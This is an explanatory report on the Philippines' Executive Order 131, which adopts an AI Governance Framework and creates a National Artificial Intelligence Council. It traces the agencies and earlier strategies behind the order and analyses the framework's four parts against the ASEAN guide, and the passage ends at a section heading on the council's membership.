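# The Philippines' Executive Order 131 and the National Artificial Intelligence Council

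## The order and the offices it concerns

Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. signed Executive Order No. 131 (EO 131) on 12 November 2026. The order adopts an AI Governance Framework, which sets the direction for government policy on AI, and creates a National Artificial Intelligence Council to coordinate the agencies that have to carry out the framework. The council reports directly to the president, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026). The Executive Secretary, who heads the president's office, chairs the council, and the vice chair is the secretary of the Department of Economy, Planning, and Development (DEPDev), the planning ministry that drafted the framework. The council's remit also covers the government's other AI initiatives, according to Europa Press' *El presidente filipino ordena adoptar un marco nacional de la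 IA* (2026).

The Palace presented the order to reporters at a briefing on Saturday, 14 November, two days after the signing. Philippine outlets reported the news over the following two days, including Philstar.com in *Marcos creates national AI council, adopts governance framework* (Daguno-Bersamina, 2026). Some foreign coverage confuses the two dates. Europa Press, a Spanish news agency, wrote that Marcos had ordered the measure "this Saturday", the day of the briefing. Short gaps between signing and release are common in the Philippines. Marcos signed an earlier order, EO 108, on 26 January 2026, and the public first saw it on 5 February (Gita-Carlos, 2026, Philippine News Agency).

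The order was signed in the week of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) summit in Manila. On the day of the Palace briefing, ASEAN's economic ministers signed an agreement in the city to ease online trade across borders. *Asean signs digital economy pact as PH pushes responsible AI adoption* (Silvestre, 2026) reports both that agreement and a call from the Philippine finance secretary, Frederick Go, for responsible adoption of AI to support jobs and business growth. The head of the United Nations urged ASEAN to spread the benefits of AI more widely (Silvestre, 2026, *UN chief urges Asean to widen access to AI benefits*).

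ASEAN has had a guide to AI governance and ethics since 2024, and Europa Press describes the Philippine order as in line with it. But the guide did not oblige Marcos to act. A few months before the signing, *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* (Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan, 2026) pointed out that adoption and enforcement of ASEAN's guidelines depend on each member state's discretion and capacity.

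### The purposes the Palace gave

Palace Press Officer Claire Castro gave the president's reasons at the 14 November briefing. *Castro: AI must not erode Filipino hospitality* (Docot, 2026), published by the news site VERA Files, quotes her in Filipino. She told reporters that Marcos wants a single direction (*iisang direksyon*) and clear governance for the use and development of AI in the country. She also said that the order should make the use of AI responsible, safe and ethical, with enough protection to keep the public's trust. She named workers and businesses among those who should benefit, and contrasted AI that improves people's lives with AI that merely advances technology.

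Castro's remarks that day went well beyond the order. Docot's article took its headline from her comments on hospitality, which she wanted Filipinos to preserve "even if the entire citizenry becomes tech-savvy".

Of the aims she listed, a single direction for AI policy is the one a president can advance most by signing an order, because the departments that make the policy already answer to him. Public trust and gains for workers depend far more on what employers, software companies and regulators do, and for those aims the legal form of the measure starts to matter.

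### An executive order and a Republic Act

In the Philippines, the president alone issues executive orders. The Administrative Code of 1987, which the ChanRobles Virtual Law Library reproduces, reserves them for "rules of a general or permanent character" that carry out powers the president already holds under the Constitution or a statute. Congress passes Republic Acts, which can place duties on companies and private citizens and punish those who break them. An executive order mainly instructs the executive branch, and it can bind private parties only where a statute already lets the president do so. In April 2026, for example, Marcos suspended excise taxes on some petroleum products through EO 114, whose title in The Lawphil Project's *Executive Orders* cites the section of the tax code he relied on. An executive order is also easier to undo than a Republic Act because a later president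 can rewrite it without going to Congress. In May 2026, Marcos amended one from 2008.

(The Administrative Code is, confusingly, an executive order too, No. 292. President Corazon Aquino issued it in July 1987, shortly before a newly elected Congress convened, while she still held the power to make laws.)

EO 131's main authority is over the government itself. Under the Administrative Code, the president has control of all executive departments, bureaus and offices. In Philippine administrative law, control includes the authority to direct how a subordinate office does its work and to reverse its decisions. The president has only general supervision over local governments, so the order applies less directly to a city hall that buys an AI system than to a national department.

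Departments can write rules in their own fields, but a department secretary may not attach penalties to administrative issuances unless a law expressly allows it. A private AI developer who ignored the framework would therefore face a fine only if an existing statute provided for one.

Congress can also delegate more power to the president than the code gives. Republic Act 12231, the Government Optimization Act, which Marcos signed in August 2025, authorizes the president to strengthen, merge or abolish executive agencies whose functions overlap or are no longer suitable (Esguerra, 2025).

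### Who does what on AI

Several offices were already involved in AI policy, which helps explain Castro's phrase "single direction." By the middle of 2025, the science department was preparing policy recommendations for the president, the technology department was working on a governance framework, and the planning agency had published a note on what the government should do. Six offices appear repeatedly in the rest of this report.

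**The Executive Secretary** runs the Executive Office, the part of the president's office that passes orders to the departments. Under the Administrative Code, the secretary is responsible for implementing presidential directives, and may decide matters that do not need the president's personal attention and sign papers "By authority of the President". The secretary brings authority more than expertise to AI policy, because the secretary can speak to other Cabinet secretaries on the president's behalf and a department head cannot.

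EO 108 abolished the post of special assistant to the president for investment and economic affairs and moved its functions to the Executive Secretary, so the council's chair is also responsible for that work. Ralph Recto was Executive Secretary in April 2026, when he signed an order on foreign technical assistance, as Cabato (2026) reported in the Philippine Daily Inquirer. Whoever holds the office chairs the council, which matters because Cabinets change. Marcos swore in new appointees in the week before the summit, according to Ayeng (2026), in *PBBM highlights creativity, safety*.

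**DEPDev**, formerly the National Economic and Development Authority (NEDA), is the government's economic planner. Its interest in AI began with economic growth and public services. NEDA's *Policy Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed public and private AI projects, described the barriers to wider adoption and proposed priority actions, with governance and ethics as concerns across all of them.

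The department then took charge of the framework. In April 2026, Rosemarie Edillon, one of its undersecretaries, expected to finish it within two months (Desiderio, 2026, *Government targets AI governance framework in 2 months*). By September, the department's secretary, Arsenio Balisacan, was waiting for the president's final approval (Inquirer, *AI governance framework coming*).

**The Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT)** is responsible for the government's digital systems and much of the policy around them. It issued the June 2026 rules on AI in the public sector with the Civil Service Commission, which oversees government employment. DICT also has considerable influence over the data that government AI systems might use. Under July 2026's EO 119, it co-chairs a committee with the National Security Council on how agencies classify their data, and agencies have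 three years to comply fully, as PTV News' *PBBM modernizes outdated gov't data classification framework* explains.

DICT also wanted to write the national rules. Slides from June 2025 on the website of the Philippine Institute for Development Studies (PIDS) show the department developing a "proposed AI Governance Framework" with other agencies and setting up an expert panel on frontier technologies. Marcos eventually adopted a framework from DEPDev instead.

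DICT Secretary Henry Aguda has claimed that the Philippines ranks first or second in Southeast Asia in areas such as AI policy, governance and skills. Allan Cabanlong, a former assistant secretary there, publicly questioned that claim in October 2026 (Newsbytes.PH, *Ex-DICT asec. questions Aguda's claim on PH AI ranking in Asean*, 2026).

**The Department of Science and Technology (DOST)** leads research. After consulting experts, other agencies, companies and universities, it developed the National AI Strategy for the Philippines (NAIS-PH), which Marcos approved in May 2025, according to the Presidential Communications Office's *PBBM: Make best use of AI for national dev't*. In June 2025, Castro announced that Marcos had told the department to lead research, compare practices in other countries and make regular recommendations on deploying AI, according to the same office's *Malacañang pushes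 for responsible AI use, warns vs disinformation ahead of SONA*.

Since 26 February 2026 DOST has also had a National Artificial Intelligence Center for Research and Innovation. The center is meant to address practical gaps such as scattered computing infrastructure, limited data and weak routes from research to deployment. DOST-ASTI's *Launch of the National Artificial Intelligence Center for Research and Innovation* (2026) also lists the lack of a lasting institution to coordinate AI capabilities once individual projects and their funding end. The center covers research and computing, while the new council covers policy across the government, and the two bodies will have to work out how to divide their responsibilities.

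**The Department of Trade and Industry** approaches AI from a business perspective because it promotes investment and supports small firms. It published a national AI roadmap in 2021 and a second version in 2024, before DOST's strategy. Its consumer protection duties are also relevant to AI products that companies sell to the public.

**The National Privacy Commission** enforces the Data Privacy Act of 2012, which applies to AI systems that process personal data. This covers much of what AI already does in the country. Tupaz and co-authors list hiring and credit scoring among the automated decisions that affect Filipinos, and both use personal data. Because its mandate comes from a Republic Act, the commission can act against private companies in a way that EO 131 alone does not permit. It is attached to DICT for policy coordination, but attachment in Philippine law is a lateral relationship,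 much looser than a secretary's control over the department's own bureaus.

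## How the government came to issue the order

In 2021 the trade department published the Philippines' first National AI Strategy Roadmap, a plan for building an AI industry. It covered digital infrastructure, training, research and regulation, and warned that uncertainty about the rules could hold the industry back. Four years later the government had still neither passed an AI law nor set regulatory policy through executive action, as Jose Miguelito Enriquez, a researcher at Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, pointed out in Fulcrum's *Philippine AI Governance* (2025).

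The department updated the roadmap in July 2024 to cover generative AI, which produces text and images. *National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 (NAISR 2.0)* (2026), the roadmap's entry in a policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), dates the start of the department's consultations to 2019 and lists NEDA and the technology, science, education and labor departments among the participants. The update divided thirty tasks among government agencies and assigned lead responsibilities for them. It also listed obstacles, including a shortage of computing power and skilled people, few local uses of AI that small firms could copy, and unsettled law on intellectual property and deepfakes.

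According to the roadmap's OECD entry, the trade department planned to write a governance framework with the regulators for privacy, intellectual property and competition, among others. It also wanted a committee of experts on AI and data ethics to oversee the use of AI, check compliance and give regulatory guidance. The department was therefore already planning the two main parts of EO 131, a framework and a body to oversee it, in 2024, although the council that Marcos created is an inter-agency body rather than a committee of experts.

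In his speech at the launch, Arsenio Balisacan, then NEDA's secretary, thanked the trade department for championing AI and promised to help with the policy, legal and regulatory work (Balisacan, 2024, *Message of Support*). He also warned that public institutions' limited capacity impeded the oversight of AI. He plainly regarded the trade department as the leader at that point, but less than two years later his own department was drafting the framework.

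In the roadmap, the trade department could assign tasks to the science department, but only the president could make the science department carry them out, and more consultation would not have changed that.

### NEDA's case for an executive order

A team under NEDA Undersecretary Krystal Lyn Uy took up this problem in NEDA's February 2025 policy note. The note carries a disclaimer that its conclusions do not necessarily reflect NEDA's views, so it was not formal policy. The team said "overlapping mandates" among DICT, DOST and the trade department were a source of confusion and inefficiency. It also argued that the lack of clear rules was slowing adoption, because many organizations, especially in the public sector, hesitated to use AI when they could not tell who would be responsible for a wrong or biased decision.

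The paper called for one national strategy, led by a single agency or office, and argued that the strategy needed legal form. It recommended that the president issue an executive order naming the lead agency and giving the other departments work that suited them. For example, the science department could advance research while the health department looked after patient safety.

They drew on foreign examples. In Vietnam, a decision by the prime minister had given several ministries specific AI tasks, and Thailand had set up a national AI committee in 2022. They treated Malaysia as a warning, since its agencies planned most of their AI work separately and ran up needless costs. They also used the American executive order of October 2023 as a model because it gave federal agencies tasks and deadlines, but President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, five days after the cut-off date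 for the note's data.

The paper proposed that each sector develop its own AI rules, with help from councils of officials, companies, academics and civil society groups. It warned that uniform rules could stifle the technology before anyone understood its benefits and risks in the Philippines. It also suggested a body to monitor progress and align policies across the government, but listed it among the complementary measures for the longer term. The executive order and the lead agency were among the "foundational priorities" for immediate action.

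The paper proposed that the Philippine Statistics Authority lead on data governance, but it left open the hardest question, which was who should lead on AI regulation. Its closing table lists six institutions responsible for regulating AI: NEDA itself, DICT, the National Privacy Commission, and the trade, science and justice departments. The table does not say which of them would settle a disagreement among the others.

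### The science department's study and strategy

The science department, DOST, took the lead for a time. On 26 March 2025 the National Innovation Council approved a technical group to study AI. The council is a government body that gives grants for innovation projects, and NEDA's secretary is its vice chair. NEDA (2025) announced the decision two days later. DOST would form and lead the group, with experts from industry, universities and government. They would examine what AI could do, how it might develop and how well prepared the country was, and their findings would inform the government's AI policies.

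Balisacan supported this sequence. He said the country urgently needed a national approach to align public and private efforts, but that to achieve this, "we need to understand precisely what we are dealing with".

Marcos approved the strategy, NAIS-PH, less than two months later, on 20 May 2025, at a meeting in Malacañang, the presidential palace. According to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. approves national AI strategy*, he had told the science department in March to develop a comprehensive AI framework, and NAIS-PH was the result. It is unclear how much the study group contributed. The article does not mention the group, and eight weeks is a short time to study a country's readiness for AI, consult companies, universities and agencies, and write a strategy.

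NAIS-PH covers infrastructure, the workforce, innovation, data governance and policy, and the deployment of AI across sectors. Its vision is that by 2028 AI will drive innovation that benefits the whole country, improve governance and help build globally competitive industries. The trade department's roadmap had already addressed many of these topics, with sections on infrastructure, workforce, research and governance.

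The governance part consisted largely of policies still to be written. In June 2025, weeks after the approval, the Presidential Communications Office said the administration was developing a national framework for the ethical and responsible use of AI. The approval also fell short of what NEDA's authors had recommended, which was an executive order that named a lead agency and gave each department a role. Newsbytes.PH reports only that Marcos approved the strategy at the meeting.

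NAIS-PH also did not clearly replace the older roadmap. The Philippines' contact point for the OECD database added the trade department's roadmap on 24 April 2026, eleven months after Marcos had approved NAIS-PH, the science department's strategy. The listing does not show that the roadmap was still in force, but a foreign investor who looked up Philippine AI policy that week could have found it instead of NAIS-PH. Both documents have "National AI Strategy" in their titles.

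### Several plans and nobody in charge

Other plans appeared alongside these two. By June 2025, DICT was working on its own proposed governance framework. On 25 June, the Private Sector Advisory Council (PSAC), a body of business leaders and industry experts that advises the president, presented a National AI Upskilling Roadmap to Marcos, and he approved it (Geducos, 2025, *Marcos OKs AI roadmap*). At the launch of AGAP.AI, an education department program, Marcos said that the government was establishing a "Philippine AI Program Framework", according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Marcos says AI will be key to preparing Filipinos for future jobs*. Newsbytes.PH had used almost the same name for the contents of NAIS-PH, so Marcos may have been referring to the existing strategy rather than another plan.

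Two departments also set up separate AI research centers. The trade department had launched its Center for AI Research with the 2024 roadmap and intended it to be the country's hub for the field. In February 2026 the science department opened its own national center.

Duplicate plans waste money and staff time. Duplicate rules are worse, because people outside the government have to work out which ones to follow. Before the May 2025 elections, the Commission on Elections banned campaigns from producing deepfakes for disinformation, and DICT announced that it was preparing a similar directive. Enriquez warned that if agencies went on like this, without a law or executive action behind them, the result could be overlapping mandates and a convoluted set of rules. He thought that executive action could lay the foundation for a regulatory framework, as it had in Singapore. (An executive order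 could solve only part of the deepfake problem, since the Constitution makes the Commission on Elections independent of the president.)

No department could end the duplication, because they all had equal rank. The president's approval gave NAIS-PH more weight than the trade department's roadmap had, but the science secretary still had no authority over the technology secretary, who could continue with a separate framework unless Marcos ordered otherwise.

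Enriquez blamed a shortage of staff with technical expertise as well as poor coordination. He thought the shortage could leave harmful uses of AI unpunished even after new laws had passed. Balisacan had made a similar point about capacity in 2024. A coordinating body can tell two agencies to stop writing the same rule, but the agency that writes it still needs staff who know enough about AI to write it well.

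### DEPDev drafts the framework

By the spring of 2026, NEDA had become DEPDev and taken over the drafting. It unveiled a draft AI Governance Framework at National Innovation Day on 29 April (BusinessWorld, 2026). Balisacan told reporters that the department had already presented a framework to Marcos and now had to write a more formal version (The Manila Times, *Govt working on AI framework to boost economy*, 2026). The department had also shown the draft to stakeholders.

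Balisacan defended the project on grounds of safety as well as growth, saying that without good policy and a clear governance framework, "we expose our people to unnecessary risk". Undersecretary Rosemarie Edillon described its legal purpose more narrowly, saying that existing laws on data privacy, cybersecurity and e-commerce already covered parts of the field and that the framework would address gaps in ethics, accountability and data governance, according to BusinessMirror's *Governance framework on AI soon out–DepDev* (2026).

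DEPDev's framework would be the government's formal AI policy, while DOST and DICT would continue to run AI programs in areas such as education, health and agriculture, according to *Philippine AI governance framework set for rollout* (2026), a report in the Philippine Daily Inquirer.

Officials did not say in these reports why DEPDev should write the policy when DICT had been preparing its own governance framework. One plausible reason is that DEPDev could write policy for other agencies without favoring a program of its own. The annex of NEDA's policy note lists government AI projects run by DICT, the trade and science departments and the space agency, but none run by NEDA. DEPDev was also already linked to innovation policy, because it intended the framework to follow the National Innovation Agenda and Strategy and its secretary was vice chair of the National Innovation Council.

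Edillon expected to finish within two months, but the work took longer. She also said there would be more consultations because "the devil is in the details", Desiderio reported.

The framework was still not final at the end of June. In September Balisacan told reporters that it was "already done, more or less" and that he hoped to get it onto the president's schedule that month. According to *AI governance framework coming*, Balisacan said Marcos had given recommendations to make the framework "more workable and flexible" so that AI could become one of the tools driving development. Balisacan also promoted the framework as a way to make the government more efficient and help fight corruption.

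He did not say what Marcos had found unworkable. "Flexible" might mean lighter duties for companies or more discretion for departments, which would produce quite different frameworks. In NEDA's 2025 note, the word mostly meant that each sector could develop its own rules. Marcos may have had something similar in mind, but comparing the April draft with the signed version would be a better way to find out.

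Marcos signed the order on 12 November, six and a half months after Edillon gave her two-month estimate. Balisacan gave no reason for missing the June target. The consultations and the president's changes must have taken some time, but neither official said how much. Those steps also do not explain the wait from September to November. The signing fell in the week of the ASEAN summit, so the government may have held the announcement for it, though Claire Castro did not say so in the remarks Docot quoted from the Palace briefing.

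### The task force proposal and the council

The press reports on the draft in April and September describe a framework but don't mention a council. The proposal that most resembles a council came between those reports, from PSAC's business leaders. They recommended a National AI Implementation Task Force when they met Marcos in Malacañang on 5 August 2026, according to *PSAC proposes AI task force as PBBM pushes future-ready workforce* (Esguerra, 2026).

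PSAC complained that agencies' AI projects were fragmented. The task force would be a single coordinating body of government agencies, companies, universities and other groups. It would work on education and the workforce, on technology and research, and on policy and governance, to speed up AI adoption while keeping innovation responsible. PSAC also asked the government to release 650 million pesos from the Higher Education Development Fund for AI training in colleges and universities, starting in 2027.

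Sabin Aboitiz, who convenes PSAC and heads the Aboitiz Group, said the country already had a strategy and should now concentrate on implementing it effectively. A NEDA paper had called for a unified strategy in early 2025 because agencies were working separately. By the time Aboitiz spoke, NAIS-PH was more than a year old and PSAC was still describing the work as fragmented. PSAC was an interested party, since the task force would have given companies a place in a body that shaped AI policy. Still, its judgment fits the earlier record, in which each new plan left the departments free to continue with their own.

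Three months later Marcos created a council with a similar purpose. He may have taken the idea from PSAC, but there is no direct evidence that he did. Esguerra wrote before the order existed, and neither Docot nor Europa Press mentions the task force in reporting on the order. The business leaders did have his attention. PSAC's digital infrastructure group also gave him recommendations on AI at a separate meeting after he had signed the data classification order, EO 119, according to Aboitiz's *PSAC Digital Infrastructure Presents Resilience And Connectivity Agenda To PBBM*.

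The idea could just as easily have come from inside the government. A NEDA paper had suggested both an executive order and an oversight body eighteen months before PSAC made its proposal, and the same ministry went on to write the framework. The trade department had called for an expert committee even earlier. By August 2026, so many people had proposed a central body that Marcos hardly needed PSAC to suggest one, although its proposal may have encouraged him to act.

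PSAC wanted a task force that included companies and universities and would carry out the national strategy, whereas Newsbytes.PH describes the council as an inter-agency body that coordinates the framework's implementation. The council's remit over other government AI initiatives presumably includes NAIS-PH, so it may do much of the work Aboitiz had in mind.

Marcos also departed from NEDA's advice. The 2025 note had called for a lead agency, which would have meant putting one department above the others or giving the job to another office. He made the Executive Secretary the council's chair, who runs none of the departments that had been writing AI plans.

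## What the AI Governance Framework says

The AI Governance Framework has four parts: ethics and principles, standards and assurance, a risk-based policy toolkit, and enabling resources. Newsbytes.PH reports that it sets the direction for AI policy, regulatory coordination, institutional development and capacity building. Europa Press gives almost the same list and calls it a strategic roadmap. These descriptions suggest that the framework is a plan for the government's own rule-making, so software companies will probably not know their duties until agencies write rules under the framework.

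The names of the four parts leave much of their meaning unclear. The draft that DEPDev's Rosemarie Edillon presented in April 2026 helps explain what the department may have meant, but it is an imperfect guide because Marcos asked for changes before he signed.

### The April draft

Edillon said the goal was "a trusted, inclusive, and ethical AI ecosystem" that would speed up innovation and make the country more competitive, BusinessMirror reported. The draft had four policy directions.

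One goal was to protect national interests and sustainability. Edillon wanted AI to "safeguard the sovereignty and long-term sustainability of the Philippine economy and society", according to *Philippine AI governance framework set for rollout*. Her reported remarks don't specify what she meant by sovereignty, which in AI policy can mean anything from keeping government data in the country to relying less on foreign models.

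Another was to support innovation through what she called a "supportive and adaptive environment" for research, development and deployment. That included making sure developers could get the data they needed, Desiderio reported.

The draft also took a human-centered and rights-based approach, under which AI systems should uphold dignity, equity and society's well-being. The remaining direction covered privacy, security and accountability, with "robust safeguards for data owners, developers and even users". Edillon may have meant that developers would have to follow the safeguards, or that the safeguards would protect developers, perhaps including their intellectual property, which was among the concerns the draft identified.

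The directions on innovation and privacy can conflict. For example, a hospital network that wants to train a diagnostic tool needs many patient records, and the patients may not want to share them. The framework can encourage agencies to release data that does not identify anyone, or to agree on common safeguards for sharing the rest, but it cannot relax the Data Privacy Act, because an executive order cannot override a statute.

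According to BusinessMirror, the draft called for oversight at every stage of an AI system's life: identifying the problem, collecting data, developing and testing the model, deploying it, monitoring it and retiring it. Suppose a welfare office wants software to flag doubtful claims for aid. Under this approach, someone would first have to ask whether software is the right solution. Later checks would cover whether the data represents poor rural families fairly, how often the software flags honest claimants, and whether its error rate rises after a year of use. When retiring the system, the office would have to decide what to do with the data and any open cases.

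An agency can oversee every stage more easily when it builds its own system. An agency that buys a chatbot based on a foreign company's model has little say in how that company collected its data or trained the model. It can still test the chatbot before buying it and monitor it afterwards, so most of the oversight would happen at the later stages.

BusinessMirror reports that the draft covers cybersecurity threats, ethical concerns, intellectual property problems and the environmental cost of energy-intensive data centers. DEPDev Secretary Arsenio Balisacan also wanted to prevent harm to women and children in particular. The reported list does not mention dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models, such as help with making weapons or actions outside their operators' control, though the list is not exhaustive. Balisacan said he was interested in what he called "small AI",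 meaning local tools for farming, schools and health care. A government that expects to use mostly small systems has some reason to concentrate on privacy and errors. But Filipinos also use large foreign models, and a framework built around small AI could miss their risks.

### Ethics and principles

Two public statements suggest what this part of the framework contains. In April, Edillon spoke of dignity, equity and rights. In November, Claire Castro stressed responsible, safe and ethical use at the Palace briefing. Both were talking about AI in the country generally, so the principles probably apply to companies as well as government offices. They would be guidance for companies unless another law made them binding.

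In September 2026, while the framework was awaiting the president's approval, Balisacan's department urged agencies to keep human oversight and accountability when they use AI to monitor public programs and support decisions (Lopez, 2026, *DEPDev chief warns against blind reliance on AI in gov't*). If the framework includes the same principle, an official who cancels a contract because software flagged it would still be accountable for the decision.

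The principle of human oversight is clear, but it leaves the hard details to later rules. An official who approves three hundred software recommendations a day is technically overseeing the system, but probably isn't checking much. The rules will need to specify how much time a reviewer needs, what information the reviewer sees, and whether the person affected can request a second review.

A bill for an AI Regulation Act shows what more specific provisions might look like. According to *Policy Brief AI Regulation Act* (2026), from UP CIDS, a research center at the University of the Philippines, the bill would give people the right to know that a machine had made a decision about them, get an explanation a layperson can understand, contest the decision and have a human review it. A person turned down for a loan could use those rights against the bank, but would have much less to rely on with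 only a principle of human-centered AI.

Government offices also have to distinguish the AI Governance Framework from a similarly named document, Joint Circular 003, which contains the June 2026 rules on AI in the public sector. The circular also sets out principles, but it is a separate set of rules with its own requirements for agencies. The law firm Baker McKenzie titled its note on the circular *Philippines launches responsible AI governance framework* (2026), which could easily describe EO 131.

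### Standards and assurance

A standard is a written specification for a product or an organization to meet, and assurance is the work of checking whether it does, through tests, audits or certificates. For example, the International Organization for Standardization helped publish ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, in 2023, and outside auditors can certify a company against it. It is unclear whether the framework adopts that standard, refers to others or leaves the choice to agencies.

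This part probably matters most to companies that sell AI to the government, because departments can ask for a certificate when they buy software, within the limits of procurement law. Joint Circular 003 already affects suppliers in a similar way. Baker McKenzie notes that agencies are expected to ensure that outside providers meet the circular's standards. A supplier that has to pass an audit to win a government contract may find it cheaper to sell the same audited product to everyone.

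The usefulness of a standard depends on the tests behind it. A language model that answers questions about health benefits accurately in English may do worse in Cebuano or Ilocano, and a certificate based on English tests would not show this. Somebody therefore has to write and fund local tests, and decide whether developers may assess their own systems or need an independent auditor. Self-assessment is cheaper and quicker, but an independent audit is more credible. The cost of an audit would burden small Philippine firms more than large foreign ones.

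The public statements from April to November do not specify who will do the testing or whether agencies will publish the results. If agencies do not publish them, outsiders could not easily tell whether an audited system performs well or only has complete paperwork.

### The risk-based policy toolkit

A risk-based policy places stricter requirements on uses of AI that could do more harm. A spelling checker might need no special rules, while software that recommends which emergency patients a doctor should see first might need testing before use, a doctor's review and a record of every recommendation.

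The word "toolkit" suggests that the framework lets regulators choose among measures. Governments commonly use guidance, voluntary codes, mandatory reports, audits, supervised trials, licenses and bans. A regulator would estimate the harm an AI use could cause and then pick a suitable measure that its legal powers allow. For example, the health department might require tests for a diagnostic tool, while the education department might only issue advice on homework assistants. This reading fits the sector-by-sector approach in NEDA's 2025 policy note and Marcos's request for more flexibility, but it is an inference from the toolkit's name, and the toolkit may turn out to be more prescriptive.

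The main alternative is a system of fixed risk tiers. The AI Regulation Act bill would sort AI into prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk uses. It presumes that certain uses are high-risk, including some biometric uses, such as face recognition. UP CIDS reports that 15 of 29 respondents preferred four tiers to a simpler two-tier system because they found four more nuanced and flexible.

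Tiers help companies plan by letting them look up a product's category before they build it, but a new use may not fit any category. A toolkit is easier to apply to new uses, though two regulators may reach different conclusions about the same software. One office might treat a credit-scoring model as an ordinary financial product, while another might consider it a serious privacy risk. The Philippines has already had trouble with agencies writing overlapping rules, and a toolkit without a common method for judging risk could cause the same problem again.

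It is unclear whether the framework sets tiers of its own. Castro's reported remarks on the order do not mention any, nor do Edillon's and Balisacan's on the draft. This is only weak evidence that there are none, since officials rarely describe a document's technical provisions to reporters. It is also unclear whether the framework prohibits any uses of AI. The president could forbid executive departments to use AI for a particular purpose, such as scoring citizens on their behavior, but a general ban covering private companies would need a basis in statute.

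Those remarks also don't define AI, and the definition would affect all four parts. If the framework defines AI broadly, a spreadsheet formula that ranks scholarship applicants might count, and offices would have to review a lot of routine software. A definition limited to systems that learn from data would exclude the formula, even if it treated applicants as unfairly as those systems did. Agencies could write their own definitions, but then the same system might count as AI in one department and not in another.

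### Enabling resources

These resources are probably data, computing infrastructure and skilled people, which Edillon and Balisacan discussed in April. The draft identified limited AI-ready data, gaps in digital infrastructure and a shortage of skilled workers as obstacles. Balisacan added energy supply and internet access.

DEPDev had reason to include resources in a governance document. The Philippines scored 0.28 out of 1 in the OECD's 2025 Digital Government Index, against a regional average of 0.37, and ranked third lowest of the eight Southeast Asian countries covered. An office that still keeps its records on paper cannot do much with AI, and it lacks good data for checking an AI system's decisions.

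*Philippine AI governance framework set for rollout* reports that Balisacan expected the framework to show which problems the government had to address and which capabilities it had to build. That sounds more like a needs assessment than a spending plan. The framework cannot provide a budget by itself, since Congress appropriates public money. Departments would have to fund new computers and training from their existing budgets or ask for more money.

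This part mainly addresses the government, with universities and companies as partners. Balisacan said in April that DEPDev wanted all three to work together on training. His reported remarks did not include a target for the number of people to train, and later plans will need one.

The same resources would help regulators. An agency that wants to audit a hiring system needs staff who understand statistics and can get access to the software. If the government offers new training only to people who build or use AI, it may lack people to apply the standards part of the framework.

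### What changed between April and November

The April directions describe aims, while the four parts of the signed framework mostly describe means, so the two lists do not match item by item. A phrase that seems to be missing may only have moved elsewhere.

| April direction | Closest part of the signed framework | How clear the match is |
|---|---|---|
| National interests and sustainability | Possibly ethics and principles | Unclear, since no part has a similar name |
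| Support for innovation | Enabling resources | Fairly clear on data and infrastructure |
| Human-centered and rights-based approach | Ethics and principles | Clear in subject, though the wording may differ |
| Privacy, security and accountability | Ethics and principles, with standards and assurance | Plausible, but the division is unknown |

The direction on sovereignty and sustainability is the hardest to match to a part of the framework. Marcos may have dropped it, but it could just as well remain as a principle or in an introduction. In April, Edillon wanted the framework to follow the Philippine Development Plan and AmBisyon Natin 2040, the government's long-term vision for the country. Both would give DEPDev a reason to keep language about the long-term health of the economy.

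Standards and assurance and the risk-based toolkit both look new, because neither appears as a heading in the April reports. DEPDev may have added them after the consultations or at the president's request. They may also have been in the draft all along and gone unreported, since Edillon was presenting it at a public event and reporters had little space for technical parts. This is fairly plausible for standards, because the draft addressed testing and monitoring.

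Balisacan also shifted his emphasis toward government work. In April he talked about farming, education and health. By September he was saying the framework would cover AI in education, health and public infrastructure, and would map out ways to shorten government processes and improve project monitoring, according to *AI governance framework coming*. The signed framework may therefore give more attention than the draft did to how the government runs its own projects, although none of the four parts mentions this in its name.

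### The ASEAN guide

BusinessMirror reported that the draft drew on global and regional models. The obvious regional model is the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which ASEAN's then ten members endorsed in 2024. The guide is voluntary and is meant for organizations that design, develop or deploy AI for commercial, non-military purposes. It is based on seven principles: transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability.

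The guide then takes an organization through four areas of work:

1. **Internal governance.** The organization decides who is responsible for its AI systems, sets up a way to review ethical questions and trains its staff.
2. **Human involvement.** It estimates how likely the system is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, and uses the answers to decide how closely people should supervise the system.
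3. **Operations.** It manages risk while it prepares the data, builds and tests the model, and monitors the system in use.
4. **Communication.** It tells users and others affected that it is using AI, and gives them a way to respond.

The guide's method is most clearly risk-based in the second area, which covers three levels of human involvement. With a human in the loop, the system only makes recommendations and a person decides. With a human over the loop, the system operates while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the system acts alone. A bank might reasonably let software recommend articles to its customers without supervision, but have a loan officer make any decision to refuse credit. An annex contains a template for assessing these risks.

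The framework appears to resemble the guide in several respects. Both start from ethical principles and use risk to decide how much control an AI system needs. The April draft's stages, from identifying a problem to monitoring the result, also resemble the guide's advice on operations. The guide recommends that governments develop talent, support start-ups, invest in research, provide governance tools and raise public awareness, which is close to what "enabling resources" seems to mean. Many national frameworks share these features, so the similarities don't prove that DEPDev copied the guide.

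The biggest difference is probably who judges the risk. Under the ASEAN guide, the organization that builds or uses a system assesses its risk and chooses the level of human control. This is practical because the organization knows the system best, but the organization also has a commercial interest in a low estimate. A policy toolkit for the government would let regulators make or at least check that judgment. If the signed framework leaves the assessment to companies, it will be much closer to the ASEAN guide than its name suggests.

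The technology has also changed since 2024. The original guide was written for what it calls traditional AI, and ASEAN issued expanded guidance on generative AI in 2025, as Tupaz and colleagues note. The guide's method is harder to apply to generative models because one model can answer homework questions, draft a medical letter and write computer code, with different risks each time, so a developer cannot easily give it a single risk rating. Philippine regulators will have the same difficulty with the toolkit, and may have to assess each use separately while relying on foreign developers for information about the model.

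## How the council is set up and what it can require

Marcos gave the National Artificial Intelligence Council the job of settling disputes when two regulators rate the same software differently under the risk-based toolkit. Departments will find the council hard to ignore because it reports directly to the president and its chair, the Executive Secretary, can speak on the president's behalf. The council has much less power over anyone outside the executive branch.

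### Members, staff and money

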